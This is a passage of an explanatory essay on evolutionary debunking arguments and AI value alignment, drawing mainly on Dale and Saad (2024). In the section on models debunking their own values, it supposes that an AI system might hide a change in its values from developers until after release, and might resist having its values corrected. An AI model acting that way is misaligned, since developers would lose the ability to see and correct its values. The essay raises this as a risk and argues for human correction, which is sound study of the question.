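| Preferring inaction | Absent in the one base model that Cheung and colleagues compared | Stronger than in people |
| Preferring the answer "no" | Absent in the same base model | Much stronger than in people |
| Ranking humans above animals | Not tested separately | Stronger than in people in the boat dilemmas, absent when abilities are equal |

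The evidence about bias towards one's own group fits the inheritance argument best, because researchers found the bias in human text and in models trained on that text, and it grew stronger when they added more such text. Hu and colleagues compared similar models with and without instruction training, and found significantly less hostility to "them" after the training, but no significant drop in favouritism towards "us". The evidence about inaction suggests that later training can also create a bias. Jotautaitė and colleagues suspect that both the human text and later training contribute to models' attitudes to animals, but say they can't identify the sources definitively.

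None of this shows that any attitude is false. A model that has learned from human text to write unkindly about outsiders has presumably also learned to write that torture is wrong. If coming from human text discredited the first attitude, it would discredit the second as well. Researchers who call only the first a bias are relying on their own moral judgement, just as debunkers did when they called suspicion of outsiders a mistake. That may be reasonable, but they can't derive the judgement from the data.

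### Which values should an AI system have?

Developers who want an AI system to act well have to decide what to aim for, or choose a *target*. In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) argue that debunking arguments affect this decision whichever kind of target developers choose.

| Kind of target | Example | How debunking could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological | What people want, or would want if fully informed | People may want an AI system to take account of where their values came from |
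| Procedural | Whatever a referendum or an elected body chooses | It may affect whose preferences count, which procedure is fair, and what limits the result must respect |
| Normative | Benefiting all sentient beings, or following the true moral theory | It may remove some values, make others more credible, or change their relative weight |

A developer who aims an AI system at human preferences may still have to deal with philosophy, even though social scientists know how to measure preferences. If people would prefer to give up values that arose from a process unrelated to the truth, a system that served their preferences would have to work out which values those are.

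Voting procedures raise similar problems. If debunked beliefs about outsiders had thoroughly shaped some people's preferences, there would be a case for leaving those preferences out of the vote. Debunking could also count against excluding preferences. Dale and Saad imagine that we refuse to count digital minds' preferences, and then discover that we do so only because of the kinds of cooperation available to our ancestors. A successful argument against speciesism might support protecting animals whatever the majority preferred.

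Dale and Saad also consider a more ambitious argument, which concludes that all our values are hopelessly mistaken. If it were sound, nobody could even make a reasonable guess about what to aim for. Telling the system to follow the true moral theory, whatever it is, wouldn't help, because choosing that aim is itself a value judgement. They think such global arguments are probably the least plausible kind, since it may be more reasonable to reject an argument than to give up most of what we believe.

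Even a partly successful debunking argument should lower a developer's confidence in some values, and what she should do then depends on how she handles moral uncertainty. Suppose, for illustration, that her confidence in one moral theory falls from 60 to 45 per cent, while her confidence in its two rivals rises to 30 and 25 per cent. She will act as before if she always follows the theory she finds most credible, but she could build something different if she weighs each theory's verdict by her confidence in it and by how much is at stake.

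Constructivism doesn't fully solve the problem either. Suppose someone thinks it is always wrong to waste food, but would give up this belief after reflecting on all the facts, including facts about how it evolved. If moral truth depends on such reflection, as it does on some constructivist views, then evidence about how her belief evolved is evidence that it is false.

### Why training doesn't settle which attitudes to keep

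The usual training methods give a system values by having it learn from people. Dale and Saad argue that none of these methods, used alone, would teach it to respond well to debunking arguments.

An AI system can learn by imitating people, but someone has to choose whom it imitates. If it imitates people who handle debunking arguments badly, it will handle them badly too. For it to imitate people who handle them well, developers would have to know who those people are, but the experts disagree, and the system would learn opposite lessons from Street and Copp.

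In inverse reinforcement learning, the system observes what people do and infers what they value. Unlike an imitator, it can pursue those values more effectively than the people it observed. But learning that parents put their own children first isn't enough to determine whether this is a value to keep or a bias to correct. Even if the system started with the right values, it might change them when it came across a debunking argument.

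Reinforcement learning from human feedback relies on the fact that judging is often easier than doing. Most people can't do a backflip but can easily tell which of two attempts looks more like one, and researchers have used about a thousand such comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do it. Responses to debunking arguments are harder to judge. Dale and Saad point out that people receive a great deal of feedback from others while growing up, yet it would be foolish to rest a high-stakes decision on how an ordinary adult responded to a debunking argument. Cheung and colleagues found biases that support this caution, since the biases suggest that training on people's ratings can make moral advice less consistent.

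Dividing the work among many copies of a model might help with the parts that have clear answers, such as whether an argument is valid. It would help less with questions like whether moral belief resembles perception, where nobody agrees on how to divide the question or grade the answers.

### Could a model debunk its own values?

A system that can assess debunking arguments can apply them to itself. Kahane's schema for human beliefs needs only small changes:

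1. Training explains why the model treats honesty as important.
2. Training rewards agreement with people, and would have had the same result whether or not honesty is important.
3. So the model isn't justified in treating honesty as important.

It is controversial whether today's models have beliefs that could be justified at all. If a system does, the first step of a debunking argument, explaining where the beliefs came from, is much easier to support than it is for humans. Isserow argued that we know too little about our ancestors to say how our moral beliefs arose. Developers, however, keep records of how they trained a model and can train another one differently to see what changes.

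The second step is no stronger than the inheritance argument. If the people who provided the text and the ratings value honesty for good reasons, training has passed on a well-founded belief, as a school does when it teaches children who won at Waterloo. So showing that a model's values came from people isn't enough to debunk them. A debunker would also have to show that human values don't track the truth, which philosophers have been unable to settle.

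Even a sound argument of this kind would give the model no reason to prefer different values. It would choose any replacements by standards that also came from its training, so they would not be free of human influence either.

Dale and Saad are more concerned with what a capable system might do after accepting the argument than with whether it is sound. They compare such a system to a child from a strict religious home who keeps her doubts to herself until she leaves. A system that expected its developers to correct any change in its values would have a reason to hide the change until after its release. It might even look for arguments that would lead it to replace its values with ones that are easier to satisfy.

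Keeping these arguments away from AI systems is unlikely to work. Their premises are scattered throughout human writing, and a capable system could rediscover the arguments or find them online. It might also detect that someone had removed them and look for the reason. Training a system to accept some debunking arguments also has risks. A system that had learned from Jaquet's argument to distrust tribalism might also discard concern for friends and family, because that concern favours one's own too.

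### Revising too little

Dale and Saad conclude that an AI system should err on the side of revising its values too little, because responding wrongly to a debunking argument could make almost any powerful system dangerous, while responding correctly wouldn't make a dangerous system safe. They also want people to be able to correct the system, for example by training it to ask for approval before it does anything with high stakes. They admit that this may be hard to achieve, since a system that values something has a reason to stop others from changing that value.

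This caution can also preserve moral mistakes. If people in 1750 had built a system that rarely revised its values, it would have gone on accepting slavery, and most of the people entitled to correct it would have seen nothing to correct. Dale and Saad would answer that we need to overcome such mistakes eventually but don't have to avoid them entirely, whereas some other mistakes would leave nobody to overcome them. That is a good argument about extinction, but it is less reassuring to those who suffer in the meantime, who today might include farmed animals.

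They propose a parliament of AI systems that differ in their training or instructions. The members vote, and the parliament acts only if most or all of them agree. They hope that an argument that leads one member astray will fail to persuade the others. When members disagree, the parliament will usually do nothing. People can then replace or retrain members who have gone wrong.

Dale and Saad suggest a small trial with three copies of GPT-4, fine-tuned to respond as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a defender of common-sense morality. Researchers would show them invented evidence that humans evolved to believe premature death is bad for reasons unconnected with any moral fact. The copies would then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person doesn't exist. A single vote against would be enough to block the proposal.

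The proposal depends on the members making different mistakes, so it faces the copyist problem again. Suppose each of three members would wrongly approve a harmful act 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will approve it once in a thousand cases. But if half of each member's errors come from a shared flaw, all three will approve it in just over 5 per cent of cases.

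Asking one model to play several parts may not produce much diversity. To find difficult cases, Lee and colleagues had a model answer 657 pairs of dilemmas as a utilitarian, a deontologist and three other kinds of moral thinker. They drew the dilemmas from a set chosen for ambiguity, yet in 439 pairs no two of these characters consistently favoured opposite outcomes. Models trained on different text might disagree more, but the overlap among commercial models suggests such text is hard to find.

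Dale and Saad acknowledge other limits. Members who debate one another may collude or fall into groupthink, and running several systems costs more than running one. More seriously, the proposal assumes that doing nothing is usually the safer mistake, which is false in combat or when driving on a motorway. The research on omission bias raises another problem. If the members tend to answer "no" however the question is worded, they will reject a motion to stop something harmful as well as a motion to start it.
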